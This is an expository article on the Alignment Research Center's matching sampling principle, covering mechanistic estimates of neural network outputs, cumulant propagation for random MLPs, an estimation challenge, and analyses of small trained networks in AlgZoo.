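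Write M_θ for a network with weights θ, |θ| for the size of the weights, and x for a random input. Sampling with 1/ε² runs of the network has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the outputs. In ARC's first version of the principle, every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is advice π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|) for which, at every ε > 0,

- G runs in time O(1/ε²) · Time(M_θ);
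- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)];
- G is mechanistic.

The O allows for a constant factor. The same estimator has to work for all weights, and the same advice has to work at every level of accuracy.

This version doesn't achieve its purpose, because π can state the answer. If the network's average output is 0.49, π can be the number 0.49, and G can print it. That meets the limits on size, time and error without explaining anything.

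ARC's remedy is to ask many questions about the same network. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a context drawn at random. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

If the context c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 answers, and advice π the size of the network can list only a negligible fraction of them. To do well on a random context, π has to contain information that helps with nearly all contexts. If c had only 10 bits, π could list all 1,024 answers for any network with many more weights than that, so the remedy needs a large number of contexts.

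G only has to match sampling on average over contexts, so it may be badly wrong in a few of them. ARC could not require accuracy in every context, because c might encode an arbitrary program for the network to run on x. The advice is fixed before c is known, so G would have to analyze even the worst possible program without any advice specific to it.

### Randomness that still has to be computed

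The principle does not imply that everything has an explanation. ARC's example is a circuit with 100 input bits and one output. Multiplying probabilities through the gates gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. If the 2^100 outputs were unrelated coin flips, a difference of 0.01 would be about 20 trillion standard deviations, so there must be some structure, perhaps gates that share inputs, as in the small AND circuit.

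Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first 10 bits. The circuit then has 1,024 distinct cases, and it might output 1 on 502 of them. With 1,024 coin flips, a shortfall of 10 from the expected 512 is less than one standard deviation, so it needs no explanation. The advice is that only the first 10 bits matter, and G then has to run the 1,024 cases to find the 49%.

If G has too little time for that, it runs as many cases as it can and counts each of the others as one half. The typical errors, for a circuit whose 1,024 outputs are random, are as follows:

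| Runs of the circuit | Sampling | G with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| 512 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0 |

G is more accurate than sampling throughout, but with 512 runs its typical error is still half that of sampling. This is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general, although it expects to do much better on highly structured networks.

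The same reasoning applies to larger circuits. If 40 bits mattered, there would be about a trillion cases, too many to run. But the average of a trillion coin flips is typically within 0.0000005 of one half, so G could return 0.5 without running any of them, and sampling would need about a trillion runs to be as accurate. When the unexplained randomness comes from K unrelated cases, either K is small enough to compute every case or the randomness nearly averages out. A proof could not rely on this averaging, because it must allow for the worst case.

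### Why the advice might never outgrow the network

A proof can grow without limit as it accounts for more unstructured noise. The matching sampling principle rules this out for the advice π by assumption. ARC assumes this partly because it wants to learn the advice alongside the weights during training, which would be slow if the advice were much larger than the weights.

The other reason is that if a network's non-redundant structure far exceeded its size, that would itself be an outrageous coincidence. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each is one of 2^320,000 possible networks. Suppose π lists k independent facts, each true of half of all networks. About 2^(320,000 − k) networks then satisfy all of them, so no network should satisfy many more than 320,000 such facts by chance. If one did, there should be a reason, and stating that reason would shorten the list.

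This argument relies on the no-coincidence principle, so it isn't separate evidence for the principle. It also limits the number of independent facts about the network, but not the work needed to derive their consequences. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation leaves that work to G, and the principle simply requires G to finish in the time that sampling takes. If the conjecture is wrong about trained networks, the reason could well be that the advice is short but takes G too long to use.

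Advice of this size is enough for some problems where certificates are hard to find, such as the random matrices with hidden signs. For n = 1,024, the signs take 1,024 bits to write down, while the matrix has 524,800 independent entries. Given the signs, G can compute the total they produce in one pass through the matrix, but this leaves open whether anyone could find the signs.

ARC expects compression to capture structure because any rare property that is easy to state makes a network compressible in principle. If one in 2^k networks has the property, a network that has it can be specified by its position in a list of all such networks, which takes k fewer bits than writing out its weights. Recovering the weights from such a description would take far too long, as with AlphaZero, so ARC asks for an efficient compression, meaning a much shorter program that rebuilds the weights in time proportional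 to their size.

ARC would first look for an estimator that needs no advice and works for all weights that have no efficient compression. For any other network, π would be an efficient compression that can't be compressed further, and the same estimator would analyze π instead of the weights. For example, one can describe the top half of the circuit that always outputs TRUE and give a rule for turning it into the bottom half. This is shorter than describing both halves, and it shows the relation that explains the output.

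The hope is that a method that works for typical random weights will work for all incompressible ones. In a later overview, ARC connects this hope to sophistication, a measure of structure that ignores randomness. A random string has no short description, but "it's random" conveys everything important about it. The sophistication of a string is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a collection in which the string is typical. On this view, good advice would describe a distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. In the same overview, ARC calls these ideas half-baked and says it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example.

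### A condition without a definition

Random sampling already meets the principle's limits on time and error, on average and without advice. The principle is new only because it also requires G to be mechanistic. ARC has only a working rule for what counts as mechanistic, so nobody can prove or refute the general conjecture. A single failure wouldn't refute it either, since ARC holds that if G does worse than sampling when given π, then π is missing some of the structure.

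The claim is nonetheless very strong. ARC points out that it would hold for every architecture if it held for one special case, in which θ is an arbitrary computer program that must stop after a million steps. In that case, a single estimator would have to predict the average output of any such program, given advice no longer than the program, up to a constant. Researchers can make the claim testable by fixing one architecture and one way of choosing the weights, building an estimator that everyone would accept as mechanistic, and comparing its error with that of sampling.

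## Results on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has run such a comparison on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In an MLP, every neuron is connected to every neuron in the layer before. All MLPs have random weights before training starts, so ARC's May 2026 post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random MLPs to the base case of a proof by induction. Each step of training would be an inductive step, which ARC has yet to work out.

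The networks have n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, and each hidden neuron then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The weights are independent normal draws with variance 2/n, which keeps the numbers about the same size in every layer. The task is to estimate each output's average over independent standard normal inputs, given the weights of one particular network. Averaging over random weights as well would give zero by symmetry.

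### Cumulants

ARC's method uses no sampled inputs. It is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. It summarizes the distribution of the numbers in each layer with statistics called cumulants, and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's.

The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X. The second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y, and κ(X, X) is the variance of X. Cumulants of third and higher order measure joint relations that pairs of variables don't reveal, and for a normal distribution they are all zero. The average of a product is a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups, with one cumulant for each group:

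E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

Setting κ(X, Y) to zero in the first line gives the rule for multiplying averages, so dropping a cumulant is a way of presuming independence. In the small AND circuit with the shared input x2, for example, the two inner gates have a covariance of 1/16, which is the difference between the first guess of 1/16 and the true probability of 1/8.

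### A worked layer

Take two independent standard normal inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons that receive the sums

z1 = x1 and z2 = 0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2.

Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6 because both include x1. This step is exact because cumulants transform by a simple rule under weighted sums.

Each neuron then applies ReLU, which gives a1 and a2. For a standard normal input, the output of ReLU has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. These figures can be calculated exactly because they involve only one neuron at a time. The covariance of a1 and a2 is harder to calculate, so the method estimates it by multiplying the covariance before ReLU, 0.6, by the average slope of ReLU at each neuron. The slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its average is 1/2, and the estimate is 0.6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.15. The true covariance is 0.180.

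Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives u = a1 − a2. Its mean is 0, and its estimated variance is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. The method treats u as normal, dropping its higher cumulants, so it estimates the average of ReLU(u) as 0.399 × √0.382, or about 0.246.

The true average is 0.178. If we had also ignored the covariance, we would have computed a variance of 0.682 and an estimate of 0.329, so tracking that one relation removed more than half of the error. Most of the remaining error comes from treating u as normal, when u is exactly 0 whenever z1 and z2 are both negative, which happens about 35% of the time.

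This network is far too narrow for the method. In a layer of 256 neurons, u would be a weighted sum of 256 numbers. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is usually close to normally distributed when the weights follow no pattern.

### Choosing what to drop

ARC's algorithm has a setting K, which is roughly the highest order of cumulant it keeps. In a random network of width n, the correlation between two neurons in the same layer is typically around 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256, and higher-order cumulants are smaller. Dropping everything above order K leaves a squared error proportional to 1/n^K, so the estimates are more accurate for wider networks.

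Some terms, however, are too large to drop. At a correlation of 1/16, the shortcut for covariances is only about 2% too low. Applied to a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance, it gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27% too low. A wider network doesn't reduce this error, because a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1. ARC therefore separately handles statistics in which the same neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that summarizes the next order. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method did worse than sampling.

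So ARC could not presume that every relation was negligible. Its researchers had to work out which ones mattered, and they credit their goal of beating sampling with leading them to these details. That work applies to all wide random MLPs. The advice π for any particular network is empty, because random weights have no special structure to point out. The unstructured noise that lengthens a proof therefore does not lengthen this explanation.

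### How much time it saves

Sampling takes 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each, or about n²/ε² steps in all, to reach a typical error of ε standard deviations of the output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that a version of cumulant propagation needs only n/ε² steps.

The case K = 2, which tracks means and covariances, shows where the factor of n comes from. Multiplying the covariance table by the weights takes about n³ steps, the same as n runs of the network. Sampling with n runs gives a squared error of about 1/n, while K = 2 gives about 1/n². With either method, halving the typical error still takes about four times as much computation.

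The theorem requires that the number of layers stay fixed while the width grows, and that ε² shrink at least as fast as 1/n² but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For larger tolerances, the paper proves only that the method matches sampling. The proof also requires the neurons to apply a polynomial function, which ReLU is not. ARC believes that more work would extend the proof to other functions.

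ARC estimated the true averages by running each network on 2^34 (about 17 billion) random inputs, far more than any method in the comparison was allowed. For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. They sometimes matched sampling's squared error with less than 1/100 as many operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. A standard refinement of sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. These experiments used ReLU, and results were similar with two other common activation functions, GELU and tanh.

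These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, ARC's method is often slower than sampling, though it is still faster on networks with two hidden layers. A small share of the operations takes most of the time, and the researchers wrote these in ordinary, unoptimized Python. ARC expects better code to largely close the gap.

### Where the length went

The advice is empty, but the calculation grows quickly with K:

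| Highest order K | Distinct cumulants of that order in a layer | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 million |
| 2 | 32,896 | 480 million |
| 3 | 2.8 million | 11 billion |
| 4 | 183 million | 2 trillion |

(Width 256, with four hidden layers. The operations come from the leading terms of ARC's counts for the fastest version of the method.)

The network has 327,680 weights. A single layer has almost nine times as many third-order cumulants and more than 500 times as many fourth-order ones. ARC found a compressed way to store the highest order, which reduces the count from n^K to n^(K−1), up to a constant factor. Even so, the intermediate results at K = 4 are much larger than the network. A heuristic explanation of noise can therefore be short even when the calculation based on it is long. Higher precision makes the calculation longer.

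A proof that guarantees the accuracy of the K = 3 estimate for one of these networks would need the same calculation, plus a bound on the effect of everything the estimate leaves out, including 183 million fourth-order cumulants in each layer. The most direct way to bound the effect of these cumulants is to calculate them, which is the work that stopping at K = 3 was supposed to avoid. Cumulant propagation assumes they are small instead of calculating them.

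ARC's theorem proves that this presumption is right on average over random weights. This limits how common bad estimates can be. If the average squared error over all networks is e², then at most 1% of networks can have an error above 10e. But the theorem doesn't identify the exceptions, and it guarantees nothing about any particular network given to the algorithm. By contrast, each proof about networks that pick the largest number held with certainty for one particular set of weights, however those weights came about.

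### Rare events

ARC also tested the method on small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate by sampling. It replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the output was 1 if a neuron's total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the total exceeds 3. At K = 3, the estimate took about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. For events rarer than about one in 5,700, sampling with that many runs has a higher average error than guessing zero.

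Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, 100 times smaller than sampling could estimate. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below sampling's limit. For even smaller probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

One alternative estimated the mean and variance of the neuron's total from samples, then treated the total as normally distributed. It did worse than the methods that used third-order cumulants. Calculating the mean and variance by cumulant propagation instead of sampling made little difference, so most of the error came from ignoring higher-order cumulants. A description that is good enough for the average output can therefore be too coarse for rare outputs, and adding the missing detail takes more computation.

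This result is encouraging because the problem that worries ARC most is showing that something almost never happens, which is particularly hard to do with proofs. But this is an easy version of that problem. The rare event is an unusually large sum in an untrained network, so it has no special cause, such as a secret password, that the estimate could miss.

### Deeper networks

Errors in cumulant propagation build up from layer to layer, whereas sampling's error doesn't depend on the number of layers. ARC conjectures that the squared error of cumulant propagation, relative to the variance of the outputs, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and its measurements roughly fit this. At K = 3, doubling the number of layers would make the squared error eight times as large. With width 256 and eight hidden layers, the method was already worse than sampling at K = 4.

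In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition to find better algorithms for random MLPs. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as depth grows. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

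The first scored phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports one entrant's finding that, with 32 layers, estimates from the first two orders of cumulants alone had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Higher orders helped little at that depth. Another entrant found that the gain from ARC's K = 3 method fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32, where it was also unstable. Successive doublings of the depth multiplied the error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8. At K = 4 and 32 layers, the program ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB. The leaders had published nothing, so the survey doesn't cover their methods.

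A third entrant found a consistent error in the K = 2 estimates. Multiplying them by 0.992 cut their squared error by about a factor of three. At this depth, the corrected estimates were as accurate as K = 3 estimates and took 1/500 of the compute, but nobody had derived the factor from theory. This is a small example of missed structure in networks with entirely random weights. Fitting a factor to some networks and applying it to others also breaks ARC's working rule for mechanistic estimates, at least until somebody can explain the factor.

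Several contestants used cumulants to improve sampling instead of replacing it. If one can calculate the average of some quantity inside the network, one can correct the output for the difference between that average and the quantity's average in the sample. One entrant did this with the activity of the sixth layer and reduced the squared error by a factor of 2.4. The gain depended on how accurate the calculated average was.

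For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower (width 1,024, 16 layers) to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio L/n fell from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where ARC's method did well. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, the method's relative error at a given K should be about as low as in those networks. AIcrowd still expected depth to be a challenge. Submissions closed on October 17, 2026.

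### Half-spaces

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also found mechanistic estimates for random systems other than MLPs. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, another of its posts from May 2026, covers problems in which the output is a product of many simple random factors.

One example is the problem of finding the probability that all k neurons in a layer with random weights are active at once. Each neuron's weights define a flat boundary through the center of an n-dimensional space, and the neuron is active on one side of it, called a half-space. The probability is the share of all directions that lie in all k half-spaces.

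If the half-spaces were unrelated, the answer would be 1/2^k. But two half-spaces that face in similar directions overlap more than that. Let v1 and v2 be vectors of length 1 that point straight into two half-spaces, and let x be a vector of independent standard normal numbers, so that its direction is random. The function that is 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside has the best straight-line approximation

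1/2 + (v1·x)/√(2π).

Multiplying this by the corresponding function for the second half-space and averaging over x gives

1/4 + (v1·v2)/(2π).

The constant part alone gives 1/4, the answer under independence, and the second term corrects for the overlap. If v1·v2 is 0.1, the estimate is 0.26592 and the true share is 0.26594.

With more half-spaces, ARC multiplies them in one at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with its best approximation by a polynomial of degree at most d, to keep the expression from becoming unmanageably long. Matching sampling with 1/ε² draws requires d to be the largest whole number for which n^d is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, matching 10,000 draws takes a quadratic polynomial, which has 5,151 coefficients. The total time is proportional to kn/ε², the same as for sampling. Most of the difficulty was in updating the polynomial fast enough.

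The polynomial loses information at every step, so ARC had to decide what to keep. The remaining factors are random, but one can use their known distribution to calculate which features of the running product are likely to affect the final average, and keep only those. As with cumulants, one analysis covers every random instance, so no instance needs its own advice.

### Random formulas

The same approach estimates the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-CNF formula, the kind whose refutations in resolution must be exponentially long. These results are consistent because a refutation must show that no assignment satisfies the formula, while an estimate can leave that open. For the formula with 600 clauses over 100 variables, the presumption of independence gives an estimate of about 10^−35. If someone had planted a solution in the formula, the true fraction would be at least 2^−100,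 or about 8 × 10^−31. An estimate near zero has a tiny absolute error either way, but only a refutation could rule out the solution.

Matching sampling is a low standard for a formula like this one, because sampling would almost certainly give an estimate of zero too. The standard is more demanding when the formula has few enough clauses that a sizable share of assignments satisfy them all.

Michael Winer of ARC found a second method for random 3-CNFs that assumes less. It breaks each factor of the product into a small number of simple components. The components can have any sizes, even ones an adversary picks, as long as their signs are random. The earlier calculation of how small errors add up similarly relied on random signs.

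### Permanents

The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum over all the ways of choosing one entry from each row without using any column twice. Each choice contributes the product of its entries. A 10-by-10 table has 10! (about 3.6 million) such products, and the task is to estimate their average.

ARC's November 2025 post listed permanents of random tables of 1s and −1s among the problems ARC had solved. The May 2026 post calls this case trivial. Any two of the products in a permanent differ in at least one entry, and that entry is as likely to be 1 as −1, so the products are uncorrelated. A guess of zero therefore has a typical error of 1/√(10!), or about 0.0005, and sampling would need about 3.6 million draws to do as well. The presumption of independence is correct here, and no explanation could add to it.

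Tables of 0s and 1s are harder. The products are never negative, and two products that share entries tend to be 1 together, so the relations between products matter. ARC's method for this case still does worse than sampling. For half-spaces and random 3-CNFs, its methods match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. ARC has released its working notes on these problems and hopes to describe the methods in a later paper. The guarantees again hold on average over random instances.

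### How far beyond sampling?

For a while, ARC hoped for something stronger than the matching sampling principle. Sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N after N runs, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to being faster than sampling by a logarithmic factor.

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that the conjecture holds for several problems, including random CNF formulas. One of their results concerns the covariance of the outputs when one linear operation follows another, as in a network without ReLU or any similar step. It holds even for the worst choice of operations, not only for random ones. But the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample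 and the disproof in a collaboration between the two organizations. The matching sampling principle is unaffected because it doesn't require an estimator to be faster than sampling.

### Cases that remain open

Even for random MLPs, ARC does not know whether a mechanistic estimate can match sampling when the number of layers grows with the width. It also does not know this for narrow networks, where the width stays fixed while the required precision rises. In narrow networks, higher-order cumulants need not be much smaller than lower-order ones, and increasing K can make the estimate worse. ARC has also listed random transformers and random convolutional networks as unsolved problems. Networks whose random weights depend on one another, or come from a non-normal distribution, are open problems as well.

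ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, using each result as the next input. The weights that produced a pattern therefore also act on it at the next step, so small relations can reinforce one another, whereas each layer of a random MLP has fresh weights unrelated to the patterns earlier layers produced. Recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, and ARC thinks interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in a random one than in a random MLP. An estimator that handled random recurrent networks might therefore be a large step toward one that works in general.

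## Results on trained networks

Wide random networks are comparatively easy to estimate because most high-order relations between their neurons are small enough to leave out. Training can make some of those relations large. The advice π, which was empty for random networks, is supposed to specify which ones the estimator should include.

### What training changes

An estimate can miss such a relation even among three numbers. Let X and Y be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z be their product. Any two are independent, so the averages and covariances are the same as for three independent coin flips, but the third-order cumulant is 1 instead of 0. A neuron that is active only when X + Y + Z exceeds 2 is active a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth of the time for three coin flips. Cumulant propagation that tracks only averages and covariances gives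 the same estimate in both cases.

In a random network, relations of this kind are weak and the next layer's weights are independent of them, so their effects mostly cancel. Training can produce weights that make the effects add up. In the earlier example of 1,024 small errors, random signs practically never produce the worst-case total, but training could move the total toward that worst case if doing so improved the network's answers.

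The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that advice could specify which high-order relations to track, with a small update at each step of training. But a layer of 256 neurons has about 183 million distinct fourth-order cumulants, so listing them individually takes about 27 bits each. Advice as long as the weights of ARC's four-layer random networks, about 10.5 million bits, could list roughly 380,000 cumulants, or 0.2% of those in a single layer. If many more mattered, the advice would have to describe them by a rule instead of listing them.

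One possible rule is a distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doubts this works quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights. The advice might then need to describe the function's output instead of the weights.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC also used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. At each step, the researchers adjusted the smaller network's weights to lower a mechanistic estimate of the difference between the two networks' outputs. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. The paper suggests that the estimates may have been less accurate because they have good guarantees only for random weights. But the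 method also does poorly on narrow random networks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training.

### Finding the second-largest of two numbers

Heuristic estimates sometimes work on trained networks. Wu's estimator very closely estimated the accuracy of a trained network that picks the largest of ten numbers, but that network has only one attention step and no other layers. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, most of which nobody fully understands. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second-largest.

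These networks read one number at a time. At each step, they update a list of neurons, h, by the rule

h_(t+1) = ReLU(A·h_t + b·x_t),

where x_t is the new number and A and b are weights. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the highest score gives the answer. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

| Weights | Neurons | Numbers read | Accuracy | ARC's best estimate |
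|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that is adequate |

The smallest network only has to tell which of two numbers, x0 and x1, is smaller. One can rescale its neurons, without changing its answers, so that b is (+1, −1). Suppose that x0 is positive. After both numbers, the two neurons hold

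ReLU(x1 − r·x0) and ReLU(s·x0 − x1),

where r and s come from the weights in A. In the trained network, r is between 0 and 1 and s is at least 1. The network subtracts p times the first neuron from q times the second, where p and q are positive, and answers that x1 is smaller if the result is positive.

If x1 is below r·x0, only the second neuron is active, the result is positive, and the answer is right. If x1 is above s·x0, only the first neuron is active, the result is negative, and the answer is right again. In between, both neurons are active, and the result is

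(p·r + q·s)·x0 − (p + q)·x1.

In this region, the network is always right only if the two coefficients are equal. For example, r = 0.8, s = 1.2 and p = q = 1 give 2·x0 − 2·x1, which has the correct sign. If s were 1.3 instead, the network would be wrong whenever x1 was between x0 and 1.05·x0.

Negative values of x0 give three more regions, with different weights in place of r and s. ARC found that in the two middle regions, the trained network's coefficients agree to within about one part in 2^11, or 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore tilted very slightly away from the line x0 = x1. Its mistakes lie in the two thin wedges between these lines, which cover

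1/(2π × 2^11) ≈ 1/13,000

of all directions. This is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

ARC also counted the surprise of this explanation. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether the magnitude of each of the four weights in A is above or below 1, takes 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions takes 4 bits, and checking the close agreement in the two middle regions takes 22 bits, 11 for each. The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains.

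The 4 bits for the outer regions may be unnecessary. Only one neuron is active there, so the ratio of the coefficients is the size of one of the weights in A, which the first step already compared with 1. Under Hilton's rule, a fact that follows from earlier ones adds nothing to the total, so the total would be 36 bits. With either count, most of the surprise comes from coefficients that training probably had to make nearly equal. ARC therefore thinks the total plausibly matches the amount of optimization, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

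ARC also used the explanation to find a perfect version of the network, in which every weight is +1 or −1. But the presumption of independence contributed almost nothing, because the analysis covers every region, much as a proof would.

### Why checking every region stops working

Within a region, each ReLU stays either on or off, so the network computes fixed weighted sums of its inputs. Each further step can divide the regions again, and their number grows exponentially with depth. ARC says that a similar case-by-case account of a much deeper network would not count as a full understanding, because its surprise would far exceed the number of bits in the weights. It would also be too slow to compete with sampling at any reasonable computing budget.

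The smallest network has two regions after the first number and six after the second. If the number of regions kept tripling, there would be 39,366 after ten numbers. The 432-weight network has 13,824 bits of weights, at 32 bits each, so even one bit of surprise per region would be nearly three times too much. That network has 16 neurons instead of two, so its number of regions could grow much faster. Running it on 39,366 sampled inputs would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points.

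Unlike a proof of the exact accuracy, a heuristic explanation may leave regions unchecked. But ARC's working rule forbids assuming that the unchecked regions resemble the checked ones, so the explanation must give some other reason to expect the network to be right in them.

Accepting a guess in place of a proof therefore doesn't shorten a case-by-case explanation. A shorter explanation has to use a pattern that covers many regions at once.

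The patterns ARC found in the 32-weight network were approximate symmetries. The perfect version of the ten-weight network shows how a symmetry can save work. Reversing the signs of both inputs has the same effect as swapping the two neurons, so a proof for positive x0 also covers negative x0. In a trained network, a symmetry like this holds only approximately, so using it introduces some error.

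ARC produced two estimates for the 32-weight network, which use different symmetries and different amounts of computation. When tested on noisy versions of the network, as Wu's estimator was, the estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smallest one. It again used its analysis to build a better network by hand, this one 99.99% accurate.

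### The network with 432 weights

The next network ARC studied closely was too deep for this approach, so the researchers looked for neurons with recognizable functions. Neurons 2 and 4, of the network's 16, receive almost no input from the others. Together they track the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. For the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.7, the pair holds (0, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.7), then (1.2, 0).

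Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the difference between the maximum and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar differences, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and has an accuracy of 99%.

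The trained network has only 16 neurons and makes more mistakes than the handmade network. ARC could not match most of its neurons to those in the handmade network, and most of the 11 neurons that ARC had not explained are densely connected. ARC therefore knows a good method for the task and where part of it appears in the trained network, but it cannot calculate from this that the accuracy is 95.3% rather than, say, 90%.

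The small leftover terms that made the proofs difficult also appear here. ARC's descriptions of the five neurons treat some small weights as zero and others as exactly +1 or −1. The description of neuron 1 relies on those of the other four, so it inherits their errors. ARC did not account for these errors, and notes that they matter more for more complicated neurons. An estimator could treat the errors as unrelated, but in a recurrent network they may reinforce one another instead of cancelling. Nobody has worked out how much they cancel in this network.

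Wu's network has about 20 times as many weights as the 432-weight network, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Depth matters more here, because the smaller network applies ReLU ten times in a row, and each result affects all the later ones.

ARC invited other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate for the 432-weight network that matches the squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC suggested averaging the error over noisy versions of the network, or preferably over networks trained from different random seeds. ARC would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks, including this one, a major research breakthrough.

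Some readers of the post have made progress on understanding how the network works. One fitted a formula to the activity of four neurons, using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, but the reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this behavior and had not looked at most of the other neurons. According to a reply to another reader, an estimate would still require deducing such correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

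That other reader, Martin Keane, divided the neurons into groups with different roles, such as comparing a new number with the maximum. Keane also found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% when all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero, which makes the analysis much simpler. Once one knows which neurons are on at each step, all the steps combine into one matrix for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy.

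But this simplification also removes the network's mistakes, which an estimate has to account for. An analysis that ignored the eight smaller numbers would predict an accuracy of 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Sampling typically gets that close after about 20 runs. A better estimate would have to include how the smaller numbers interfere with the two largest, which brings back many of the regions the simplification avoided.

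As of late September 2026, the Alignment Research Center's blog had announced no solution to the challenge.

### Training only the second layer

ARC's most developed theoretical work on training concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer. The weights from the inputs to the hidden layer are random, and training sets only the weights from the hidden layer to the single output. In the November 2025 post introducing the matching sampling principle, ARC reported substantial progress on this case but not a full solution.

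The estimate has to match sampling for every choice of the trained weights, on average over the random weights. Cumulant propagation is unreliable here because some choices of weights can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones. ARC therefore works with the function f that gives the output neuron's total before its final activation function. The average output can be estimated from enough cumulants of f.

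ARC approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs. With a single standard normal input x, a simple example is

f(x) = a·x + (b/2)·(x² − 1).

Its mean is 0, its variance is a² + b²/2, and its third-order cumulant is 3a²b + b³. Each cumulant is a sum of products of the polynomial's coefficients. With many inputs, a becomes a list with one entry per input, b becomes a square table, and the coefficients of higher-degree terms form tables with more dimensions. All of these are called tensors. To calculate a cumulant, one multiplies copies of the tensors in every permitted arrangement and adds up the results. For a general f, there are infinitely many arrangements.

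The tensors serve as the advice π. The principle allows advice about as long as the trained weights, which number one per hidden neuron. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, for example, the tensors for degrees 1, 2 and 3 have 100, 10,000 and 1 million entries. According to ARC, all the tensors an estimate needs will fit within this limit if the estimate only has to match sampling with fewer runs than there are hidden neurons. ARC also believes one could learn the tensors during training, alongside the weights.

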